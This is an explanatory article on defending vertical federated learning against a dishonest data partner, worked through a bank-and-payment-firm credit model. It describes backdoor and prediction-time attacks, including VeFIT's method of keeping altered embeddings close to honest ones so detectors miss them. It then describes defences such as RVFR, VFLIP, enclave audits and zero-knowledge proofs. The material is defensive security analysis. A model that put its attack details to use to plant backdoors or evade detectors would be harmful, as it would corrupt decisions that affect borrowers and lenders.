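The solutions to the generals' problem don't carry over either. Signed messages solve it for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order. A signature on an embedding would show only that the firm sent it, which the bank already knows. And if the commander is the traitor, a solution guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants all follow the same bad order. The firm is in the commander's position for its own data, so even a perfect protocol would deliver its false embedding unchanged. The bank therefore can't use the two-thirds rule to work out how many honest partners it needs.

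The bank can use correlations. For example, people with high incomes tend to spend more, and people who miss loan payments often miss other bills too. Most of the defences below depend on such patterns.

### Limiting influence by design

Clipping and normalisation limit the size of an embedding, but not how heavily the top model relies on it. Irureta and colleagues' system, Split-MoPE, adds a component that does not use the partner's data. They designed it mainly to handle customers missing from some parties' records.

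Split-MoPE replaces the top model with several small classifiers, called *experts*, one for each combination of parties that includes the active party. A bank with one partner has two experts, one for its own embedding and one for both embeddings together. Each additional partner doubles the number. Another small network, the *router*, gives each expert a weight g between 0 and 1, and the prediction is

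ŷ = Σ gᵢEᵢ(zᵢ) / Σ gᵢ

where Eᵢ is an expert's prediction and zᵢ contains the embeddings it uses. The bottom models are pretrained and stay fixed, so the firm sends its training embeddings once and receives no gradients that it could read or copy. The method needs no trusted reference data, but it does need a suitable pretrained model for each party. For tables, Irureta and colleagues turned each row into a line of text and used a language model to produce the embedding.

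The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each design lost when noisy parties joined two useful ones. LASER is an earlier system that averages embeddings.

| Dataset | Noisy parties | Joined embeddings | LASER | Split-MoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4.67 | 6.46 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5.92 | 22.31 | 3.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 8.34 | 14.61 | 3.15 |
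| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 18.81 | 40.18 | 20.38 |

Irureta and colleagues call the added parties "noisy or malicious", but these parties sent random numbers throughout and had no target class. The router learned to give no weight to any expert that used their embeddings. A firm that wants the bank to approve applicants who pay the firm would send useful embeddings during training, so the router would learn to give weight to experts that use them. With one honest partner and no noise, the bank-only expert received an average weight of 0 and the joint expert 0.99, so a partner that started cheating after training could influence almost the whole prediction. The firm could also affect the weights, because the router takes the firm's embedding as input.

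The bank could instead keep the weights on the two experts fixed. For the applicant the bank scores at −1.2, the bank-only expert would predict 0.23, and a malicious firm could raise the joint expert's prediction to 0.99 by sending 5.95. Equal weights would give 0.61, which is still above an approval cut-off of 0.5. The bank-only expert would need about 65 per cent of the weight to prevent the approval, but an honest firm would then have much less influence on the prediction.

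The distance filter of Zhang and colleagues needs its adaptive weights because a filter alone can reject honest embeddings from a rare class. Suppose 950 of 1,000 customers repaid and have embeddings near 1.2, while 50 defaulted and have embeddings near −1.5. The average is about 1.07, so a filter that rejects embeddings more than 2 away from it would reject every defaulter's embedding, even when it is honest.

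### Reconstructing honest embeddings

RVFR tries to recover what a dishonest party should have sent. It begins with *quarantined training*, in which the bank trains each party's bottom model separately with a temporary top model. A malicious party then cannot affect the gradients that the others receive. The bank stores the resulting embeddings in a table H, with one column per customer, and splits it into

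H = L + E

where L contains the honest embeddings and E the corruption. To find the split, RVFR assumes that a few underlying patterns explain L and that E is zero for all but a few customers. In the simplest version it minimises

‖L‖* + λ Σⱼ ‖eⱼ‖

where ‖L‖* is small when few patterns are enough to describe L, eⱼ is the corruption in customer j's column, and λ sets the balance. The full method learns the patterns with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, so they need not be linear.

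Next, RVFR *purifies* each customer's embeddings. Among all combinations l that fit the learned patterns, it looks for the one that minimises

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖

where hᵢ is what party i sent. The bank trains the final top model on these purified embeddings and repeats the purification for every prediction.

Suppose three parties' honest outputs always equal the same number, s, a general measure of creditworthiness. Two parties send −1 and the firm sends 2.5. The sum of the absolute differences between s and these three numbers is smallest at s = −1, so RVFR replaces the firm's number with −1. Purification here takes the median, which works because the three parties are fully redundant.

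If the firm also has information of its own, u, its honest embedding is s + u. The 2.5 it sends then fits the patterns exactly, with s = −1 and u = 3.5, so RVFR leaves it unchanged. RVFR therefore cannot correct the part of an embedding that depends on information only one party has.

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove exact recovery under conditions that exclude this case. More than half of the parties must be honest, and no change that fits the patterns may fall mainly on a minority of the parties. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has learned the true patterns. For the linear version, this is guaranteed if the fraction β of poisoned records satisfies

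β / (1 − β) ≤ 9 / (121μr)

where r is the number of independent patterns and μ, which is at least 1, measures how far any pattern depends on a few customers. Even in the best case, μ = 1, a backdoor in 1 per cent of the records falls within the guarantee only if seven patterns or fewer describe all the parties' embeddings.

The experiments used NUS-WIDE and the gradient-replacement backdoor. The table gives percentages.

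| Defence | Two parties, attack success | Two parties, accuracy | Four parties, attack success | Four parties, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 86.6 | 49.3 | 86.4 |
| Noise on gradients | 35.3 | 82.4 | 31.7 | 85.3 |
| Gradient sparsification | 23.5 | 84.4 | 12.7 | 86.2 |
| RVFR | 9.5 | 86.2 | 3.6 | 83.5 |

The recovery theorem requires more than half of the parties to be honest. With two parties that means both, so the theorem does not apply when one is malicious. The fall from 99.3 to 9.5 per cent is therefore an experimental result without a guarantee, and it comes from a single dataset and attack. RVFR needs no separate set of clean records, but it assumes that the malicious party behaves normally on most records. It also adds a calculation to every prediction, and the bottom models cannot learn to complement each other because they are trained separately.

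### A consistency check with three parties

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) also uses an autoencoder, but judges each party's embedding by a vote based on the others. It relies on a difference between training and prediction. In training, a clean-label trigger appears only on records of the target class. At prediction time, the attacker adds it to records of other classes, so it appears beside other parties' embeddings that it never accompanied in training.

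The bank trains the autoencoder on the embeddings from the last pass of training. It hides some parties' embeddings and teaches the network to fill them in, sometimes from all the other parties and sometimes from just one. For a new record, the bank predicts each party's embedding from each other party's and measures the error:

s(j→i) = ‖(prediction of hᵢ from hⱼ) − hᵢ‖

An error above party i's threshold counts as one vote against the embedding. The threshold is the average error in training plus ρ standard deviations, with ρ usually set to 2. Cho and colleagues reject an embedding if the votes against it exceed half the number of parties.

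Say the bank, the payment firm and the phone company each send one number. The firm's training errors average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its threshold is 0.8. The other two each have a threshold of 0.9. For an applicant who has paid for approval, the bank sends −1.2, the phone company sends −0.6 and the firm sends +2.5.

| Number under test | Predicted from bank | Predicted from firm | Predicted from phone company | Votes against |
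|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, 2.5 | −0.1 (error 2.6) | – | 0.1 (error 2.4) | 2 |
| Bank, −1.2 | – | 1.4 (error 2.6) | −0.8 (error 0.4) | 1 |
| Phone company, −0.6 | −0.7 (error 0.1) | 1.3 (error 1.9) | – | 1 |

Half of three is 1.5, so two votes are enough to reject the firm's number. The firm's false number also produces one vote against each honest party, which is too few to reject that party's number.

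The autoencoder then rebuilds all three numbers from the two that remain, perhaps as −1.1, 0.0 and −0.7. If the top model adds them up, the total is −1.8 and the repayment probability is 0.14, compared with 0.67 under attack. The firm's honest number, +0.5, would have given 0.21. The bank makes the right decision but loses the firm's real information about this applicant.

Under the voting rule, an embedding in a two-party system needs more than one vote against it to be rejected but can receive at most one, so the check can never reject anything. With four parties, all three others must vote against an embedding. With eight, five must do so, which means that if three parties collude, all five honest parties must vote against each colluder's embedding to reject it.

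Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced average attack success from 84.4 to 7.6 per cent. The table shows results for four parties, one of them malicious, when the attacker knew the training labels. BadVFL here is the attack by Xuan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Attack | Success, undefended (%) | Success, VFLIP (%) | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, VFLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadVFL | 97.5 | 5.5 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
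| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 99.8 | 2.8 | 75.5 | 73.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | BadVFL | 100.0 | 12.5 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100.0 | 6.3 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Bank Marketing | BadVFL | 92.1 | 12.5 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Bank Marketing | VILLAIN | 100.0 | 9.4 | 93.7 | 90.9 |

The small loss of accuracy in the last row means that the model makes about 44 per cent more mistakes. One likely cause is that the autoencoder rebuilds every record, including those with no rejected embedding. With three attackers among eight parties, the two attacks on Bank Marketing still succeeded about 17 per cent of the time.

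Cho and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows about the defence. This attacker adds the trigger to some records of other classes in the last pass of training, so that the autoencoder learns to treat the combination as normal. This raised the attack's success rate against VFLIP only slightly, because it also weakened the link between the trigger and the target class. Other researchers have since published attacks adapted to systems with detectors, including *VTarbel* (2025).

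It is debatable whether VFLIP needs clean data. VFLIP trains its autoencoder on poisoned embeddings, since the trigger still appears only with the target class. But Zhao and colleagues count it, along with VFLMonitor, GBD and UBD (discussed below), among defences that explicitly or implicitly rely on clean reference embeddings. A bank cannot easily obtain clean embeddings, because they come from the party it suspects.

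### When honest parties disagree

Suppose another applicant has just moved to the country. The bank has no credit history for her and rates her at −1.2. She has a new prepaid phone contract, so the phone company sends −0.6. But she paid every bill through the payment firm for six years while living abroad, and the firm honestly sends +2.5.

These are the same three numbers as in the attack, so the check rejects the firm's number and the bank refuses a good borrower. No threshold can separate the two cases, because the bank receives identical embeddings in both.

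Each of the firm's embeddings can be divided into a predictable part and a remainder:

z₂ = (prediction from the other parties' embeddings) + remainder

A sufficiently flexible top model could work out the predictable part of what the firm sends without the firm. Only the unpredictable part adds information, but a consistency check treats that part as suspicious. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the bank discard more of that information, while raising it lets a dishonest firm deviate further. In the three-party example, the firm can send up to 0.9 without being rejected, because that is within 0.8 of the phone company's prediction and the bank's vote alone is not enough to reject it.

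The check would probably make more errors on applicants with unusual records, such as recent migrants and the newly self-employed, because their records are more likely to look inconsistent. A second source of data may also help these applicants most. The bank should therefore measure how often the check changes decisions for such groups, as well as its effect on overall accuracy.

### Flagging instead of correcting

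A detector can send these cases to a loan officer instead of replacing their embeddings. VFLMonitor uses the k classes that score highest for each party's embedding. According to Zhao and colleagues, k strongly affects how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises, and the best value depends on the dataset. A loan model has only two classes, so k can only be 1 or 2. If the check compares the parties' lists of top classes, it flags every disagreement when k = 1 and detects nothing when k = 2, because every list then contains both classes.

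In *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) present GBD, which detects backdoored records at prediction time. They report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data. The tabular results are more relevant to a bank, but accuracy alone does not show how much work a detector would create.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants have paid the firm. A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applicants would flag about 48 attacks and 498 honest applicants. Fewer than one in ten flagged applicants would be part of an attack. The loan officers would also need evidence from outside the system, such as bank statements, because the embeddings don't show who is lying.

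### The cost of removing a party

If the flags keep pointing to the firm, the bank may want to drop it. This is harder in VFL than in horizontal federated learning, where a server can stop accepting a participant's updates. In VFL, the top model still takes the firm's embedding as an input.

Suppose the firm's honest outputs average +1.0. An applicant with −0.4 from the bank and a typical +1.0 from the firm has a repayment probability of 0.65. If the bank replaces the firm's number with zero, the probability falls to 0.40, and other applicants' probabilities fall similarly. Filling in the average of +1.0 instead would correct the general shift, but the model would then treat every applicant as a typical customer of the firm.

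In a neural network, the bank's bottom model trained alongside the firm's and may have neglected patterns that the firm's data covered. If the firm poisoned the training, it may also have affected the gradients that shaped the other parties' bottom models. So the bank usually has to retrain the remaining parts, set new thresholds and repeat its tests. If it replaces the firm, it also has to match customer lists again and may end up with a smaller training set. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues prefer defences that reduce an attack's effect over those that only detect it.

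Fixed bottom models make it easier to remove a party. With Split-MoPE, the bank can train new experts on the embeddings it has stored, so the remaining parties don't have to send anything again. Adding a replacement partner also requires little data exchange. Irureta and colleagues calculate that two parties with 25,000 shared records and embeddings of 384 numbers would exchange 7.68 gigabytes in 100 passes of ordinary training, compared with 38.4 megabytes when the bottom models are fixed. In any design, the bank can also keep a separate model that uses only its own data. That model may be less accurate, but it lets the bank continue lending while it rebuilds the joint one.

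### Repairing the top model

The bank may be able to remove the backdoor and keep working with the firm. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes UBD, a defence that takes this approach. Zhao and colleagues describe UBD as retraining the top model to reduce the attack's effect on a single target class, which makes it unsuitable when an attacker has planted backdoors for several classes. This limitation matters less for a loan model, because approval is the only useful target class for an attacker who sells approvals.

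Suppose a trigger raises one number in the firm's embedding by 2, and the top model gives that number a weight of 1.5 towards "repaid", so the trigger adds 3 to the score. If further training repairs the model by reducing the weight to 0.2, the trigger adds only 0.4. Variation in the same number from honest data also loses most of its effect, so the repair can make the model less accurate.

Cho and colleagues found that older repair methods did poorly, even after they tuned each one to weaken the attacks as far as possible while maintaining accuracy. One such method is *pruning*, which removes parts of a network that may carry the backdoor. On the Bank Marketing dataset, two kinds of pruning left VILLAIN's success rate at 99.9 and 100 per cent, and BadVFL's at 78.5 and 94.3 per cent.

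*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang) points out that the server in VFL does not control the whole model. For example, gradient replacement puts the backdoor in the firm's bottom model, so there may be nothing in the top model to repair. The triggerless and replay attacks exploit weights that the model needs for normal predictions.

### A bank with one partner

With only two parties, the loan system cannot use VFLIP's vote or rely on RVFR's recovery guarantee. The bank can still clip the firm's output and compare the joint prediction with that of its own model. If the firm's data turn a refusal into an approval, a loan officer can ask the applicant for evidence of the payments behind the firm's score. This catches the approvals an attacker would want, but it also delays honest applicants whom the firm's data help. The bank could limit the delay by reviewing only large loans and a random sample of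 the rest.

A third party would allow a consistency check only if its data overlapped with the firm's. A second payment company would be more useful for this than a phone company, because it would record many of the same bills as the firm. But the bank would pay twice for similar information, and the second company might add little to the model's accuracy.

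## Auditing whether a party ran the agreed model on the agreed data

A bank with one partner firm has little to compare the firm's embeddings with, but it can check whether each embedding came from the bottom model the parties trained and the data the firm agreed to use.

### Small changes that detectors miss

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called VeFIT, which shows how little the embeddings alone may reveal. The firm trains honestly and starts cheating once the model is in use. Unlike most of the earlier prediction-time attacks, VeFIT aims to make predictions wrong rather than to produce a particular class. The difference matters little in a two-class loan model, because a wrong prediction about someone who would default is an approval.

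The firm prepares the attack in advance. It infers the labels of some training records from the gradients and uses them to train a surrogate top model. In the experiments, the attacker had 10 per cent of the training labels. The firm then searches for a fixed change δ to its features and an altered bottom model f̂₂ that together minimise

λ₁ · ‖f̂₂(x₂ + δ) − f₂(x₂)‖ − λ₂ · log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the surrogate gives to the true class after the changes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The first term keeps the false embedding close to the honest one. The second grows as the surrogate becomes more confident in the right answer, so minimising it pushes the prediction towards a wrong one. The same changes work for every customer, so the firm can falsify any request without delay.

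A small change to an embedding can alter the prediction if the top model is sensitive to it. Suppose the firm's honest embedding is (0.50, 1.20), the top model weights the two numbers by 6 and −6, and the applicant's total score is 0.7. If the firm sends (0.38, 1.32) instead, the embedding moves by only 0.17, but the score falls by 1.44, which lowers the repayment probability from 0.67 to 0.32.

The table shows the joint model's accuracy with two parties when the attacker altered every answer.

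| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Credit card fraud | 98.0 | 48.6 |
| Medical images | 97.3 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 34.7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points. The two business datasets each have two classes, which the researchers balanced by adding synthetic records, so accuracy near 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The drop is smaller when the attacker alters fewer answers. A firm that altered one answer in a hundred would lower the bank's accuracy by roughly a third of a percentage point, which the bank probably wouldn't notice.

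Huang and colleagues then altered half of the answers and tried three existing detectors. On average, these caught only 29 per cent of the altered answers, and only 53 per cent of the answers they flagged were altered, compared with 50 per cent for flagging at random. The detectors look for unusual embeddings, but the attack is designed to keep its embeddings close to honest ones.

VFLIP was one of the three. Its published voting rule can't reject anything in a two-party system, so the researchers must have changed the rule for this test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how VFLIP would perform with three or more parties.

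### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

The audit that Huang and colleagues propose relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region of a processor also called an *enclave*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor isolates the code and data in this region even from the operating system. Intel, AMD and ARM offer versions. The firm cannot read or change what runs inside the enclave, even if it owns the machine.

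The bank can check the enclave from a distance through *remote attestation*. The enclave produces a report containing a hash of the code it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report is signed with a key that the manufacturer endorses. The bank verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. A one-time number stops the firm from presenting an old report.

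Attestation shows that a genuine processor started the agreed program, but not that the program received true data. The bank also has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, point out that researchers have found many attacks on trusted hardware. Some read secrets from an enclave by observing side effects of its work, so Guo and colleagues designed their system to depend on the enclave only for correct calculation, not for secrecy.

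### An audit that runs alongside the predictions

The audit, called VeFIA, puts an enclave on the firm's machine and uses a coordinator, an outside company that provides computing power.

1. Before the parties match their customer lists, the enclave computes a hash of the firm's dataset and stores it.
2. After training, the bank secretly sends the enclave the identifiers of some validation customers. If the model is accurate enough on them, the enclave stores a hash of the bottom model's parameters.
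3. For each batch of predictions, the firm computes all the embeddings on its ordinary processors. The bank secretly sends the enclave a random sample of the same identifiers.
4. The enclave checks the data and the model against the stored hashes and starts recalculating the sampled embeddings. The coordinator completes the calculation, and the bank compares the results with what the firm sent.

The enclave runs only the first layer of the bottom model because enclaves are slow, sometimes six or seven times slower than ordinary processing. The coordinator runs the remaining layers, so it receives the first layer's output and might reconstruct the firm's features from it. The parties add a term to the training loss to reduce how much this output reveals. In tests with four reconstruction attacks, the added term made the reconstructed data 72.9 per cent less similar to the originals on average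 and lowered the joint model's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The audit found every altered answer in its samples and raised no false alarms. It may still miss an attack if the sample contains no altered answers. With N predictions, a proportion K of them altered and a proportion W checked, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Huang and colleagues set W so that the enclave and the coordinator finish at the same time as the firm's ordinary processors. The last two columns give the percentage of answers the firm must alter before the audit has a 99.99 per cent chance of catching it.

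| Dataset | Predictions in a batch | Share checked (%) | Threshold from the formula (%) | Threshold in the experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 21,969 | 34.4 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42 | 11.69 | 10.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35 | 16.15 | 11.21 |

The paper's abstract gives a single threshold of 5.4 per cent, the average of the last column. This average is misleading because the highest threshold is about a thousand times the lowest. The experimental figures also look too favourable. When 11.21 per cent of answers are altered for CIFAR-10, the formula, which is exact for random samples, gives a detection chance of 99.8 per cent, not 99.99. The researchers probably ran too few trials to distinguish the two, so a bank should use the formula rather than the experimental figures.

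The trusted and ordinary calculations differed in running time by an average of 0.56 per cent, so the audit adds almost no delay, though the enclave and the coordinator do extra work. Adding passive parties, up to nine, lengthened the audit by about 5 per cent on average. The test machine had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, but Huang and colleagues note that server processors offer up to 512 gigabytes, enough for larger models.

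The guarantee holds only if the firm trains honestly and the coordinator follows the protocol and does not collude with anyone. A coordinator working with the firm could falsify the results the bank trusts. Huang and colleagues suggest using several coordinators and comparing their answers, but leave this to future work.

They also exclude attacks that read secrets from the enclave. These would be especially damaging, because a firm that knew which customers the bank was checking could answer honestly for them and cheat on the rest. The bank could reduce this risk by choosing the sample only after it has received all the embeddings. The firm could then no longer change its answers, but the bank would have to wait longer for the audit results.

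### How many answers to check

If the sample is small compared with the batch, a simpler formula is accurate enough. When a firm alters a proportion p of its answers, one random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. The chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers altered | Chance of detection with 180 checks | Checks needed for a 99.99% chance |
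|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.99% | About 180 |
| 1% | 84% | About 920 |
| 0.1% | 16.5% | About 9,200 |

Random checks therefore work well against a firm that wants to ruin the model, but badly against one that sells a few approvals. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and ten applicants have paid the firm. If the bank checks 180 applications at random, the firm has about five chances in six of going unnoticed that month. If only one applicant has paid, the chance of detection is 1.8 per cent, the proportion of applications the bank checks.

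The simple formula overstates how many applications the bank must check when the sample is a large part of the batch, because it allows the same application to be drawn twice. By the exact formula, the bank would need to check about 6,000 of the 10,000 applications to have a 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The bank can improve on a small random sample by repeating the checks each month or by targeting them. If the firm cheats at the same rate every month, 180 checks a month have an 88 per cent chance of catching it within a year, though the bank may already have made over a hundred bad loans. Checking only the approvals that the bank's own model would have refused works faster. If there are 500 of these and they include the ten sold approvals, checking 180 of them gives about a 99 per cent chance of detection.

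A lender can probably check every record, because loan applicants can wait. Huang and colleagues designed the audit for systems such as card fraud detection, which must answer many requests almost immediately. On the Bank Marketing dataset, the trusted route checked about 7,600 records in 1.7 seconds. At that rate, it could check all 21,969 in about five seconds. The bank would then catch even a single false embedding, provided that the hardware and the coordinator are trustworthy and the firm's data are true.

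### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can replace the trusted hardware. The firm first *commits* to each customer's record. For example, it combines the record x₂ with a secret random number r and sends the bank the hash c = H(x₂, r). The bank can't work out the record from the hash, and the firm can't find another record that produces the same hash. The firm commits to its bottom model's parameters θ₂ in the same way, with another random number s.

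A commitment fixes the data and the model but doesn't show that the firm used them. The firm could show this by revealing the record and the parameters, but VFL exists to avoid that. A *zero-knowledge proof* solves the problem. It convinces the bank that the firm knows values satisfying

H(x₂, r) = c₁, H(θ₂, s) = c₂ and f₂(x₂; θ₂) = z₂

where the bank sees only the two commitments, c₁ and c₂, and the embedding z₂. An honest firm can always produce a valid proof, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of proving a false statement. The proof reveals nothing else about the record or the model.

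In the summed credit model, suppose the firm has committed to a record showing that the applicant paid two bills on time and to a weight of 0.25 for each bill. The firm can prove that its output is 0.5 but cannot produce a valid proof for another value, such as 5.95.

Each commitment must also name its customer. Otherwise, the firm could reuse a reliable borrower's embedding for another customer and still prove, correctly, that it calculated the embedding from committed data. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem by tying each proof to one session and training round, so nobody can reuse it in another.

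The bank no longer has to trust a processor manufacturer, but it still depends on the mathematics and the software. Some proof systems also need a trusted party to create the initial keys. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for one by using *interactive* proofs, in which the prover and the verifier exchange several messages. These are faster to produce, but only the verifier who took part can rely on them. The bank could use such a proof to approve a loan, but not to convince a court that the firm had followed the protocol.

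### What proofs cost

Proofs for single and boosted decision trees are relatively advanced. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020) presents Pivot, a VFL system whose version for malicious parties requires them to commit to their data before training. For every possible split, each party commits to which customers would go left and which would go right. The active party also commits to the labels. The parties then prove that they used these committed values throughout training. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves that a model was trained with XGBoost on a committed dataset, but it doesn't divide the features between parties.

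For neural networks, *RoPA* (2025) checks the embeddings that parties send in VFL, keeping them secret by splitting them into random shares. It builds on SNIP, a method for proving that hidden values satisfy a given condition, and verifies proofs about eight times as efficiently as the original. The paper reports accuracy 3 to 15 per cent higher under two kinds of malicious attack.

In recent work on split learning, Sheybani and colleagues make each client prove that it has inspected its part of the model for backdoors. The proofs add less than ten seconds for a client-side model with a million parameters, and the defence cuts the attack success rate to below 6 per cent. That time is for inspecting a model, so a bank can't use it to estimate how long a proof for each loan applicant would take.

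Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, attach short, non-interactive proofs to the messages between client and server. They say that this guarantees every forward and backward calculation, but the calculation their proofs cover is much narrower:

W′ = W + K · U

Here W and W′ are the values at the layer where the model is split, before and after an update, and K · U is the weighted update. This proves that someone did the addition correctly, but not that the client ran the earlier layers on real data. The design relies on trusted outside parties to create and check the proofs. Even with only 500 to 1,000 variables, the time for each batch rose with the number of clients and the size of the calculation.

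Proving a large model's predictions is possible but takes a lot of computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reviews earlier systems that did this, first for the language model GPT-2, with heavy computation, and later for models with up to 13 billion parameters, using graphics processors. A bank's bottom model would usually be far smaller. Huang and colleagues nevertheless rejected zero-knowledge proofs for their audit, because the computation grows with the size of the model and they wanted no delay. This objection is weaker for a lender that can wait.

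### Data falsified before the commitment

None of these methods can verify that the firm's original records were true. Suppose an applicant paid two bills on time last year and bribes the firm to record 12. The firm changes its database and then commits to the false record. Its bottom model multiplies 12 by 0.25 and outputs 3. The hash matches, the proof is valid, and the enclave computes the same output. If the bank rates this applicant at −1.2, the predicted repayment probability is 0.86 instead of 0.33.

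This is the same weakness as input substitution in MPC, but at an earlier stage. The checks still help because they stop the firm from sending 5.95 or any other value that no plausible record could produce. The table shows what they catch.

| What the firm does | Does a proof for every prediction catch it? | Does VeFIA catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an invented embedding | Yes | If the sample includes it |
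| Uses an altered bottom model | Yes | If the sample includes it |
| Sends another customer's embedding | Yes, if the commitment names the customer | If the sample includes it |
| Changes a record after the commitment | Yes | If the sample includes it |
| Falsifies a record before the commitment | No | No |
| Plants a backdoor in training that a real purchase activates | Only if proofs also cover the training | No |

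In the last case, the parties commit to a bottom model that already contains the backdoor. The applicant actually bought the item that triggers it, so the agreed model runs on true data and the prediction passes every check.

Huang and colleagues argue that falsifying data before the first hash is difficult, because the firm doesn't yet know which customers the bank will use for training or prediction. Widespread falsification would also make the model less accurate, and the bank could then refuse to work with the firm. This argument is reasonable against an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but much weaker against one who falsifies the records of ten paying applicants, since ten records among 30,000 would hardly affect accuracy.

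The argument also assumes a fixed dataset. In the experiments, the records for prediction already existed when the enclave took the hash. A lender's partner receives new payments every day and new customers every month, and each update needs a new hash. Each update gives the partner another chance to falsify a record, and by then it may know who is about to apply. Pivot has a similar weakness, because a party commits to its answers for a new customer when it makes the prediction.

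Repeating the calculation doesn't help either. *Aegis* (2021), an early verification system for VFL, stored each party's training data, code, parameters and random seeds, then reran the job to check what the party had sent. It could not detect model poisoning, probably because rerunning the job on the same false data produces the same false result.

### Checking where the data came from

To narrow this gap, the bank needs evidence from before the firm's commitment. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that authentication and records of *provenance* (where data came from) are more reliable than statistical detectors. For the payment firm, a provenance record could list who reported each bill payment, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The firm can also falsify a record it keeps itself, so evidence from someone else is stronger.

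For example, an electricity company could digitally sign each payment it reports. The firm would commit to the signed reports, and its zero-knowledge proof would include a check of the signatures. The firm could then no longer invent payments unless it colluded with the electricity company, but it could still leave out reports of missed payments. To prevent this, the electricity company would have to sign a complete statement for each customer and period. This would add work for companies that have no part in the VFL system, and the sources for the systems above don't show how well it would work in practice.

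The bank can also narrow the gap by accepting only records that the firm committed to at least three months before an application. The firm then can't improve a record on the day an applicant pays it to do so, and borrowers would have to arrange the fraud in advance. However, the model would also ignore an honest applicant's most recent payments.

Spot checks test the data directly. Alaa and colleagues suggest giving honest participants a small set of validated samples that attackers don't know about. In VFL, the bank could recruit customers willing to share their own bills and compare these with the firm's records. The firm must not know who these customers are. Such checks can reveal widespread falsification, but they won't find false records for a few paying applicants unless those applicants are in the sample, so the bank should also ask for original bills when the firm's data changed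 a refusal to an approval.

Checking bills takes staff time, so the bank can examine only some applications, and the contract has to deter cheating on the rest. Huang and colleagues expect a bank that detects tampering to stop using the firm's predictions and reclaim its fees. A refund would hardly deter the firm if an applicant's bribe were much larger than the bank's fee for one prediction. If the bank examines 180 of 10,000 applications at random, a firm that falsifies one of them has a 1.8 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to be about 56 times the bribe for the firm to expect a loss. If the bank instead examined 180 of the 500 reversed refusals, the chance would rise to 36 per cent, and a penalty of about three times the bribe would be enough.

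## Testing attacks and defences under realistic conditions

A bank that has chosen its defences and audits still has to test whether they work on its own system. Published success rates are a poor guide, because researchers obtained most of them on artificially divided photographs and chose their own model settings. To make a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues built BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine backdoor attacks and eight defences on the same systems and data. They described it in a preprint in August 2026.

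### One configuration for every method

The original papers on these methods used top models with one to four layers and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. An attack that works with one combination may fail with another, so a high score may reflect only a favourable setting. BVBench trains every system for 50 passes through the data, with the same optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and a top model of two layers.

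Five of the datasets divide features between the parties according to how the data arose. CIFAR-10 is included for reference because all the original papers used it.

| Dataset | Subject | Parties | Classes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KUHAR | Human movement, from sensors | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
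| Vehicle | Passing vehicles, from sensors | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Pictures with text tags | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |

This Vehicle dataset is not the one with vehicle shapes that Pang and colleagues used.

### A stricter threat model

Zhao and colleagues give the attacker the normal powers of a passive party but no knowledge of the task. The attacker doesn't know what the classes mean or how many there are, and has no labelled records. All nine attacks need more than this, so the researchers conclude that none is feasible.

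The conditions for a practical defence are equally strict. It cannot rely on having embeddings known to be clean, or on knowing how many attackers there are or which classes they target. All four defences designed for VFL (VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD and GBD) need clean embeddings in some form, so none counts as practical. The other four defences are general methods that don't need them: adding noise to gradients, pruning small gradient values, normalising embeddings and applying dropout to embeddings.

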